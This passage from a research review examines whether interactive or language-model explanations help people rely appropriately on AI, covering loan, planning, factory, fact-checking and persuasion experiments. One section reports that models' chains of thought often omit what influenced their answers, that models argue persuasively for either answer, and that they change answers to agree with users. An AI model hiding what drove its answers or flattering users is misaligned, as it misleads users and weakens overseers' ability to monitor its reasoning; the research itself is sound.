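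Users of the dashboard and the steered chat also did about as well as they would have by agreeing with the AI more often at random. Users of the GPT-4 chat did worse. They followed 0.8 more correct predictions than people without explanations, but also 0.7 more wrong ones, so the benefit almost disappeared.

The results for RAIR are more favourable to the scripted chat. RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.60, and the chat was the only interface for which the researchers report a significant improvement over no explanation. But because they were testing four hypotheses, they had set a stricter significance threshold of p < .0125 instead of the usual .05, and the test for RAIR did not meet it (p = .026). The fall in RSR is well within the threshold and occurred with every interface.

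### Three wrong predictions

The fall in RSR is statistically strong, but it is based on very few decisions per person. The model was wrong about only three applications, and RSR counts only those that the participant had initially judged correctly, which the published averages suggest was typically one or two. A participant with one such application can score only 0 or 1, and a participant with two only 0, 0.5 or 1.

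Some participants must have started with the same wrong answer as the model on all three applications, so they had no RSR to measure. He and colleagues do not explain in their description of the measures how they scored these people. If they gave them a zero, the true RSR was higher than reported in every group. The number of wrong predictions that participants followed does not depend on this choice, and it also rose with every interface.

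A larger sample would make the group averages more precise, but participants would still all see the same three errors. The researchers selected the ten applications by how confident the model was and whether it was right. The model was highly confident when it made two of these errors. Confident errors may be especially hard to detect with explanations, because most of the evidence the model uses will tend to point to the wrong answer. People might have done better with errors on borderline applications. An experiment with many different errors could settle this.

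Another limitation is that the comparison group saw no explanation at all, so the experiment does not show that interaction caused the extra overreliance. A static feature importance chart might have had the same effect. The experiment can compare different ways of giving people access to the same explanation methods, and the dashboard and the two scripted chats had similar results.

### Did GPT-4 make overreliance worse?

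He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversations powered by a language model amplified overreliance. RSR was significantly lower with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard (0.11 and 0.29). However, they do not report a significant difference between the GPT-4 chat and the scripted chat (0.11 and 0.23), which is the comparison needed to show that a more capable conversation partner made things worse.

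They also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the experiment (publicly recording their hypotheses and planned comparisons). They describe it as a follow-up, but because they recruited these participants separately, some of the difference could come from who took part or when.

He and colleagues favour fluent wording as an explanation for the GPT-4 group's low RSR. They suggest that plausible answers strengthened an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. But the chats also differed in other ways. The scripted chats always presented their options in the same order, and people using them opened one plot, which shows how a feature affects predictions in general, about 14 times each. GPT-4 users opened it fewer than four times and made more use of feature importance, counterfactuals and what-if editing. These three methods all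 concern individual predictions, so the GPT-4 group saw more material about why the model reached its answer for a particular applicant.

Some participants also used the chat to ask for GPT-4's own opinion, not just for explanations. In the logs, the 61 participants sent 1,946 messages, or roughly three per application. About 40% were suggested questions that the interface displayed, and the rest included questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" A dashboard cannot answer that question. A loan officer who treats the chat's reply as a second opinion may think that GPT-4 independently agrees with the prediction model when it is only describing that model's output.

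GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer language models would probably interpret questions more reliably. That alone would not remove the overreliance, because the errors in this experiment came from the loan model.

### Did the chats improve understanding?

He and colleagues' tests do not support another claim in their abstract, that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats, and the researchers report that their results did not support their hypothesis about understanding. On trust, people with a dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard.

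One author's earlier thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), is more cautious. It describes an experiment with the same design and 245 participants, the same number as in the four groups that He and colleagues originally planned. According to the thesis abstract, the dashboard and the chat did not differ significantly in understanding, trust or reliance. If these are the same data, as seems likely, the later abstract gives more weight to small differences that were already known not to be significant.

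The experiment also included an objective score, on which the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their decision, and they scored higher if those features also ranked high in the model's decision according to SHAP.

This is an imperfect measure of understanding. An officer might know that the model gives great weight to credit history but think this is a mistake and base her own decision on income. She would score badly despite understanding the model. The score therefore partly measures whether people adopted the model's criteria. Consistent with this, people with higher scores agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). They were also more accurate overall (0.33), but they gave up more of their right answers when the AI was wrong (−0.30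 with RSR).

The GPT-4 group's results are more worrying on this reading, because its members accepted as many of the predictions as the scripted-chat group did (89%), but their stated reasons matched the model's less well.

### Reminding people of their own reasons

The researchers designed the steered chat to make people more critical. After a participant named the three features behind her first answer, the chat offered to show how one of them affected the model's predictions. When she opened a feature importance chart, the chat added a message about how important her own features were to the model. The idea comes from Miller's proposal that decision aids should help people evaluate evidence for and against their own judgement.

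Steering the chat made no significant difference to trust or appropriate reliance. People with the steered chat agreed with the AI slightly less than people with the ordinary scripted chat (0.85 vs. 0.89). They corrected fewer of their own mistakes (0.52 vs. 0.60) and were hardly better at keeping their right answers (0.26 vs. 0.23). With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

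The design may also have worked against its purpose. Suppose the officer wants to approve the loan because of the applicant's income, but learns from the chat that income had little influence on the prediction. She might conclude that the model has overlooked something important, or that she has given income too much weight. She can't tell from the chat which is right, because it shows what the model used but contains no evidence about whether the applicant will repay.

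### A planner that knows which goals conflict

In the planning study by Fouilhé and colleagues, participants planned an afternoon for a family that did not have time for everything. Each activity was worth points, and the aim was to choose the feasible set with the highest total. A planning program had information about which activities could fit together, but neither it nor the chat had the point values. Participants had to combine the program's information with point values that only they knew, so collaboration ought to help.

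The explanations were based on conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that cannot all be achieved together, but could be if any one were dropped. A correction is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. In the researchers' example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The only conflict is between dinner and the match, and dropping either one is a correction. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points.

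Every correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also clashed with dinner, the parent could drop dinner alone or both shopping and the match. The number of possible corrections grows quickly as conflicts are added. The actual task had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, and participants had 15 minutes.

All 131 participants had access to these explanations. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received templated answers. The other group could type questions or click suggestions in a chat, where GPT-4.1-mini interpreted the questions and worded the answers.

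People with the language model averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, compared with 20.5 for people with templates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spread, runs from about −1.2 to +1.8 points. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best plan. But the language-model group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful.

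Fouilhé and colleagues refer to evidence that people performed better with the language model, but acknowledge that the difference in scores was not significant. They give some weight to the finding that people who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), a correlation that did not appear with the templates. This does not show that asking questions helped, because people who were more motivated or better at the task may have both asked more questions and scored higher. The researchers also excluded participants who never used the explanations or never found a feasible plan, so the results are weak evidence about people who ignored the chat or gave up.

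The chat changed how people worked. Its users asked half as many questions (11.4 compared with 22.8), but the language model could turn one question into several, so it sent about 42 requests to the planner. Users often asked whether any other goal could be added to the current plan, and the chat answered by checking every remaining goal. About 62% of the questions were suggestions that people clicked. The researchers had added these suggestions after people in a pilot struggled to think of questions, much like the beginners in Kölmel's experiment who lacked a hypothesis to test.

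The planning experiment measured behaviour, by recording the plans people made, but it did not measure reliance. The planner calculated conflicts correctly, so participants had little reason to overrule the program and could safely trust it, apart from occasional errors in translation. The experiment shows that a chat may bring no measurable gain even when the system being explained is right, while the loan experiment shows what can happen when the system is wrong.

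### Chats and dashboards for factory managers

Two industrial studies compared chats with dashboards in a setting closer to everyday office work. The chats gave people access to factory data such as energy use, alarms and maintenance records, but did not explain predictions. The studies therefore provide evidence on whether conversation is a good way to get information for a decision, but only indirect evidence on explanations.

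*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory study in which 20 people used both a chat interface and a dashboard on four simulated tasks. The researchers measured accuracy, time and mental workload, and interviewed the participants. They concluded that the chat could reduce the effort of finding information, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and checking answers. Eighteen of the participants had a background in computer science, and the researchers called for larger studies.

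Figliè, Caputo and colleagues then ran a study with people who make such decisions at work. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) analysed results from 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chat based on GPT-4o, both with the same data, to complete three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

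| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Seconds with chat | Seconds with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Overall accuracy was 75.6% with the chat and 73.0% with the dashboard, but the difference was not significant (p = .188). The chat's accuracy relative to the dashboard fell as the tasks became harder. It was 10.9 points lower on the hardest task than on the easiest, a significant drop. It is less clear whether the chat led on the easiest task. Figliè and colleagues report a confidence interval for its lead that excludes zero, but later state that neither interface had a reliable advantage on any single task.

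They suggest that a single request suits a conversation, whereas many figures are easier to compare when they all stay visible on a screen. A loan officer weighing an applicant's income, debts and credit history might also find the comparison harder if each fact arrived in a separate message. But all the managers did the tasks in the same order, so those using the dashboard may have caught up partly because they were getting used to it. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of difficulty.

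Managers found the chat less mentally demanding on all three tasks, although the difference shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest. The chat may also have been more useful to people who were less comfortable with data. Among those who rated their data skills as low, accuracy was 12 points higher with the chat. However, the planned comparison between people with low and high ratings was not significant, so this result needs confirmation.

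The study measured accuracy and time from managers' behaviour, but it measured reliance by asking them after each task how likely they would be to act on the information they had received. Their willingness to act on it without checking it further did not differ significantly between the chat and the dashboard. They were more willing to rely on the chat than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. Managers who intend to verify an answer may not do so when busy, and the study did not record how often they accepted a wrong answer from the chat.

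## What happens when a language model explains its own answers?

The chats in the loan and planning experiments put other programs' calculations into words. But with ChatGPT, the same language model writes both the answer and the reasons for it. When someone asks a follow-up question, the model generates more text, usually without any separate calculation behind it.

Suppose the loan officer pastes an application into a general-purpose assistant, which recommends refusal and cites the missing credit history. She asks whether it would recommend approval if the applicant had one. A what-if editor would rerun the loan model with that change. The assistant only writes a sentence about what it would recommend, and that sentence may be wrong. To test it, she would have to open a new chat and submit the altered application, preferably several times, because a language model can give different answers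 to the same prompt.

### Arguments for either answer

Language models usually explain why an answer is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this explanation does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at the answer.

For their experiment, the researchers needed explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to 12 factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They asked GPT-4o why "yes" was the correct answer, then why "no" was, and it wrote a paragraph for each. The paragraphs resembled what it wrote when they asked only the question. But the researchers had chosen the answers, so neither paragraph could describe how the model had reached one.

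In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a class and then justify the prediction neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The prediction was the same under all three instructions for 55 of 58 students. How forceful the explanation was therefore depended on the instruction, so readers could not treat it as a sign of how reliable the prediction was.

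In both cases the model wrote its explanation after the answer was settled. Newer "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought before they answer, so this text can influence the answer. Researchers have tested in several ways whether it also includes everything that influenced the answer.

### Testing for reasons the model leaves out

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to ask it a question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C only when the remark is present, the remark probably influenced it. Researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the remark. Suppose a hint changes the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the model acknowledges the hint in 16 of those. By this measure, its reasoning is faithful in 40% of the cases where the hint mattered. The measure leaves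 out the other 60 questions because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful.

Another test is to change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research on Claude models in which the experimenters cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. If the answer stays the same after these changes, the written steps probably did not determine it. Researchers can also look for contradictions. A model may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. It may give a plausible argument each time, but the two arguments cannot both reflect a consistent method.

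Reasoning models do better on such tests than older models, but they still leave things out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that they were generally more faithful, though not entirely. According to *Lie to Me*, another study reached a similar conclusion about QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. That study used multiple-choice exam questions and only hints about the user's opinion, so it provides little evidence about other influences. Other work reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that some model families' reasoning is much easier for people to monitor than others'.

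An auditor needs a faithful explanation, but a loan officer deciding on one application mainly needs to know whether the recommendation is right. An unfaithful explanation could still help her if it contained a fact she could verify. Bad reasoning could mislead her even if the model explained it faithfully. Researchers therefore have to measure an explanation's effect on decisions separately from its faithfulness.

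### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers prepared in advance. Theta got four questions right and four wrong, and participants received no feedback. Its responses gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

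The overall accuracy in this table is the average of the published figures for right and wrong answers.

| Measure | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
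| Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer correctly. For these questions, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance in both cases, but the evidence is stronger for right answers (p = .002). For wrong answers, a rough 95% confidence interval based on the published percentages runs from −2 to +11 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Still, people did not recognise bad arguments, rating the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51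 when it was wrong.

Links to sources were more useful, raising agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of this reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Explanations may still be worth including when an assistant is right more often than Theta, which was wrong half the time. That error rate penalises anything that increases agreement. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right on 90% of questions, they would be correct about 72% of the time with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Explanations would do better than sources once the assistant was right on roughly three quarters of questions. This calculation is only illustrative, since people might treat a more accurate assistant differently, but it shows why an explanation can raise average accuracy and still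 make the assistant's errors harder to catch.

When Theta gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 27.6% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65.3% when it gave the answer alone (bottom rows of the table). This suggests that a fluent first answer can stop people from using a chat's interactive features when they most need them. Participants could write a question but did not see a reply, so the experiment does not show what asking would have achieved.

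### Length and persuasion

Even the length of an explanation can affect people's confidence in an answer. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared this estimate with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which users normally don't see. In one illustrative case, the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.46, while the reader estimated 0.95.

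They examined two gaps between the reader and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each one's confidence matches the accuracy of the answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones. People who give every answer the same confidence rating could be calibrated overall, if that rating matches the average accuracy, without discriminating between right and wrong answers.

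People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed how certain the explanations sounded to match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also chose questions across the full range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People may therefore have overestimated accuracy partly because they reasonably expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions. That would not explain the effect of length, since the extra text gave people no good reason to raise their estimates.

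Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion more directly, and their results were less dramatic than they expected. They recruited 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw one of the three styles of explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

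The neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance compared with the prediction alone (p = .03), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance appeared to fall back with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. With 80 people for each kind of explanation, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small effect.

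An exploratory analysis suggests why following the AI more often did not help, even though most of its predictions were right. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, or more, so people distinguished less well between them. Kim and colleagues found a larger increase for right answers, but the tasks differ too much to compare the results directly. Neither experiment shows that explanations gave people a reliable way to spot the AI's mistakes.

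### Screening innovations with and without written reasons

The same pattern appeared in a field experiment with real submissions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations to decide which should advance. Some worked without AI, while others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each one, either alone or with written reasons.

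Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without written reasons, were 19% more likely to agree with it than evaluators working without AI, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons increased agreement further but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Both forms of assistance led to better screening than working without AI.

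The trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes what seems to be a later analysis of the experiment, with a less favourable result for explanations. Wright reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not. The reasons also led evaluators to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two accounts differ on whether a recommendation with an explanation is better than no AI, but in both, adding the explanation did not improve the quality of decisions.

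The expert panel is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed. It is particularly hard to judge whether evaluators were wrong to reject an unconventional idea. Lane and colleagues say they have only suggestive evidence that written reasons lead evaluators to reject such ideas more often.

They found that evaluators were more likely to agree when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the different screening criteria. Checking for consistency is sensible, because an argument that contradicts itself must contain an error. But an evaluator who relies on consistency alone will accept a bad recommendation if the language model writes a consistent case for it.

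### Linking each claim to its evidence

If people have trouble judging an explanation as a whole, software could break it into pieces they can check. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such a system for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers.

PaperTrail first uses a language model to extract claims and their evidence from each paper. Each claim must be a single statement that makes sense by itself and that a reader could verify. When the assistant answers a question, the software also divides the answer into claims and matches them with those from the papers. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and relevant claims from the papers that the answer omits. An ordinary citation, by contrast, points to a whole document or passage, and the reader has to find the supporting sentence.

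Twenty-six researchers used both PaperTrail and an interface with ordinary citations. With each one, they questioned the assistant about papers and then edited a text that it had written. They trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail. However, neither their confidence in the edited text nor their reliance on the model differed significantly between the interfaces.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the original text people changed, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one version into the other and adjusting for length. This measure is objective but rough. A person who carefully checks a correct paragraph and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never read it, and correcting one number may matter more than rewriting a page. Lower trust did not lead to heavier editing, but this measure cannot show whether people made better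 corrections.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change mainly to the effort of checking and rewriting a scholarly text when the assistant had already supplied a usable draft. The additional markings also cluttered the interface, and participants had limited time. Many liked the idea of seeing the evidence for each claim but found it hard to use. A person in that position may become more suspicious of the text as a whole without having time to investigate any particular sentence.

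### A slider for the language of an answer

People also want control over explanations for reasons unrelated to checking them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026), 16 people, mostly academics with a scientific background, used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar scientific topics. One version of the chatbot had a slider with five levels of complexity, and GPT-5 mini wrote each answer at all five levels.

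Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the flexibility, and the same number found an ordinary chat inconsistent in how much detail or jargon it used. Seven asked for a particular level of complexity in their follow-up prompts, including four who had not yet seen the slider. People who moved to a simpler level wanted less jargon, less information and shorter text. These users often asked follow-up questions to get a more readable answer, not because they doubted its accuracy.

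The slider did not always change the answers as its labels indicated. Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August then tested several models on 98 scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at adjusting jargon, but it increased jargon at every step from the simplest to the most complex version for only 46% of questions. It increased the amount of information at every step for 33%. Length was easier to control, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced steadily longer answers for almost 99% of questions.

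This difference is a concern given Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length. A user who moves the slider up may get a longer answer with no more information and become more confident in it. Unlike what-if editing, moving the slider tests nothing, because the underlying answer is supposed to stay the same. A simpler version may still help if it lets a reader understand a claim well enough to check it.

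### When does asking help?

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Participants each answered three questions, then repeated them with follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested asking for step-by-step explanations or sources, or telling ChatGPT it was wrong and should try again.

Follow-up prompts made little difference to the final answers. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 repeated tasks and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Yet people's confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although a model can also repeat a mistake. The study was too small to measure the effect of follow-up prompts precisely, and people may have been reluctant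 to change answers they had already given.

People reached the right answer despite a wrong first reply from ChatGPT on 11 occasions, and on seven of these they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at sources, noticed the error and corrected it. Another participant saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car and resolved the contradiction by asking about the individual facts.

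An explanation can also contain evidence against its own conclusion. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

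People often don't check a reply even when it gives them something to check. In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The links may not explain the whole difference, because people who open them may be more careful anyway. Across all the questions with links, including those Theta got right, people spent about twice as long when they opened one.

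Simply challenging the model is less informative. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answers when users object. If the answer changes, at least one version must be wrong, but the model may have changed it only to agree with the user. Asking for more reasons has a similar weakness, because the model can give more arguments for a wrong answer as readily as for a correct one.

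The screening experiment offers some evidence that it matters whether people can check the reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the experiment, reports that evaluators who engaged more deeply with rejections based on objective criteria overruled the AI more often, especially when they could read its reasons. Those who engaged more deeply with rejections based on subjective criteria tended to agree with the AI more. The researchers did not assign people to engage more or less deeply, so other differences between evaluators or submissions might explain this pattern. But it fits the examples from ChatGPT. If the assistant's reason is that an applicant has no credit history, the loan officer can ask where the application shows this and look at that line. If the reason is that the applicant seems unreliable, asking for more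 detail may only produce a longer argument.

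## Why do people feel helped when their decisions do not improve?

In the planning experiment, people found the language model's explanations more helpful than templated ones, but their plans scored about the same with either. In the 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, interactive explanations also made people rate the assistance as more useful without improving their decisions. This may be because people overestimate how much an explanation has taught them, accept anything that looks like a reason, or like a tool better because they can control it. Or there may be no special bias, since people rating a tool usually can't see whether it improved their decisions.

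### Overestimating what an explanation has taught

He and colleagues suspected that users of the GPT-4 chat had an illusion of explanatory depth. The idea comes from research by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand the way everyday things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

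People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One suggested reason is that people who can name the parts of a device easily assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that people have no obvious way to tell when they fully understand a mechanism, whereas they either know the capital of a country or don't.

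A feature importance chart could easily create the same impression, because it names the parts of a model and gives each one a size. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which colours showed how much each item had raised or lowered the prediction. They could load new requests, or make up a request and edit it to see how the prediction changed. They then explained the model in writing, predicted its output in eight questions and saw how they had done. The study included 107 people online and 40 others in moderated video calls.

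| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants rated their understanding of the model higher once they had explanations. They then answered an average of 2.66 out of eight questions correctly, when guessing would have produced 1.86. Their ratings changed little after they wrote an explanation or answered the questions. They lowered their ratings substantially, to below where they had started, only after seeing their results. The participants with a moderator spent more than twice as long exploring the table, and many of them became less confident when they had to explain the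 model.

This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding even though they could use what-if editing, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and some of the later rise may have come from spending more time with the table. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without explanations, and a score of about three out of eight would probably lower anyone's rating.

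Psychologists also disagree about what the fall in ratings means. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon, so people may be losing confidence in general rather than discovering a particular gap. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses the further possibility that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. For example, a loan officer who says she understands a dashboard may mean that she knows which tab to open. She could be right about that and still be unable to spot a wrong prediction.

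### Text that only looks like a reason

People can feel that they understand more after seeing something uninformative. In *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes*, participants who saw a photo of a rainbow believed they knew more about how rainbows form. The researchers suspect that the photo made relevant thoughts come to mind more easily, and that people mistook this ease for knowledge.

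*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues that found something similar with spoken reasons. A researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. An explanation like this last one is called placebic because it has the form of a reason but no content.

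Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described the calculation and the system's certainty, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter their weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

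Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations and two in the group with none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other groups.

With ten people per group, this result is only suggestive. If the text had no effect, a split of none versus four would occur about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The placebic text also had some content. It told people that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to merely being given something that looked like a reason.

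Two other experiments suggest that people do notice bad explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer of them followed the AI, and people tended to go with their own intuition.

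These results may differ because of how much people already knew. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of sky is a poor reason to call a picture a dog, and most people have opinions about pop songs, but few can check a claim about an algorithm that calculates nutritional values. If this is right, empty reasons should work best on beginners, who make up most of the participants in this literature. It would help if more experiments compared real explanations with placebic ones, as Eiband and colleagues recommend. When the only comparison is with no explanation, any rise in trust could come from the explanation's content or from the mere presence of text.

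### A sense of control

People may also like interactive explanations because they enjoy having control, whether or not it changes anything, but there is little evidence for this. The extra options that pleased Bove and colleagues' participants also gave them more information, which may be why they were pleased. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, which came closer to isolating control, letting users choose the settings did not significantly raise satisfaction or self-reported understanding.

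Control might still matter because of what people think their actions achieve. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) reports two controlled experiments, with models of different quality, in which some people could give the model feedback and some saw explanations. One aim was to test whether explanations mislead people into believing that a model can examine its own reasoning and will therefore improve over time. Users expected the model to correct itself whether or not they had given feedback or seen an explanation.

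A loan officer with this belief might see a wrong prediction, edit the application until the output looks sensible, and feel that she has fixed something. But what-if editing changes only her copy of the application, so the model will make the same mistake again. Since people in the experiments held the belief without any interaction, the belief can't explain why they would prefer an interactive explanation to a static one.

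In the experiments, explanations frustrated users of the weaker model when they could not give feedback. People may therefore like interaction partly because it relieves the frustration of seeing a flaw and being unable to do anything about it.

### What a rating can and cannot measure

Even people who judge their own understanding accurately would find it hard to rate how much an AI has improved their decisions. Participants in most of these experiments never learn which of their answers were right. They also use only one interface, so they would have to guess how they would have done with another. They can still report whether the explanation was clear and seemed relevant.

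The clarity and relevance of an explanation may have little to do with whether the AI's answer is right. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study rated the quality of Theta's justifications almost identically for right and wrong answers, so these ratings are little help in deciding when to follow the AI.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two common shortcuts for evaluating explainable AI, using two online experiments and an in-person study in which people thought aloud. One shortcut is to ask people how much they trust or prefer a system. The other is to replace the real decision with an artificial proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output from its explanation. According to Krishna's *Lecture 5*, the real task was to decide whether food contained more than 30% fat, given an AI's yes-or-no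 prediction.

Buçinca and colleagues found that results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. On the real task, people's ratings did not predict how well they had performed, even though both measures covered the same decisions. Cheng and colleagues also used proxy tasks, asking people questions about an admissions model, so the gain from what-if editing in that experiment may not carry over to decisions.

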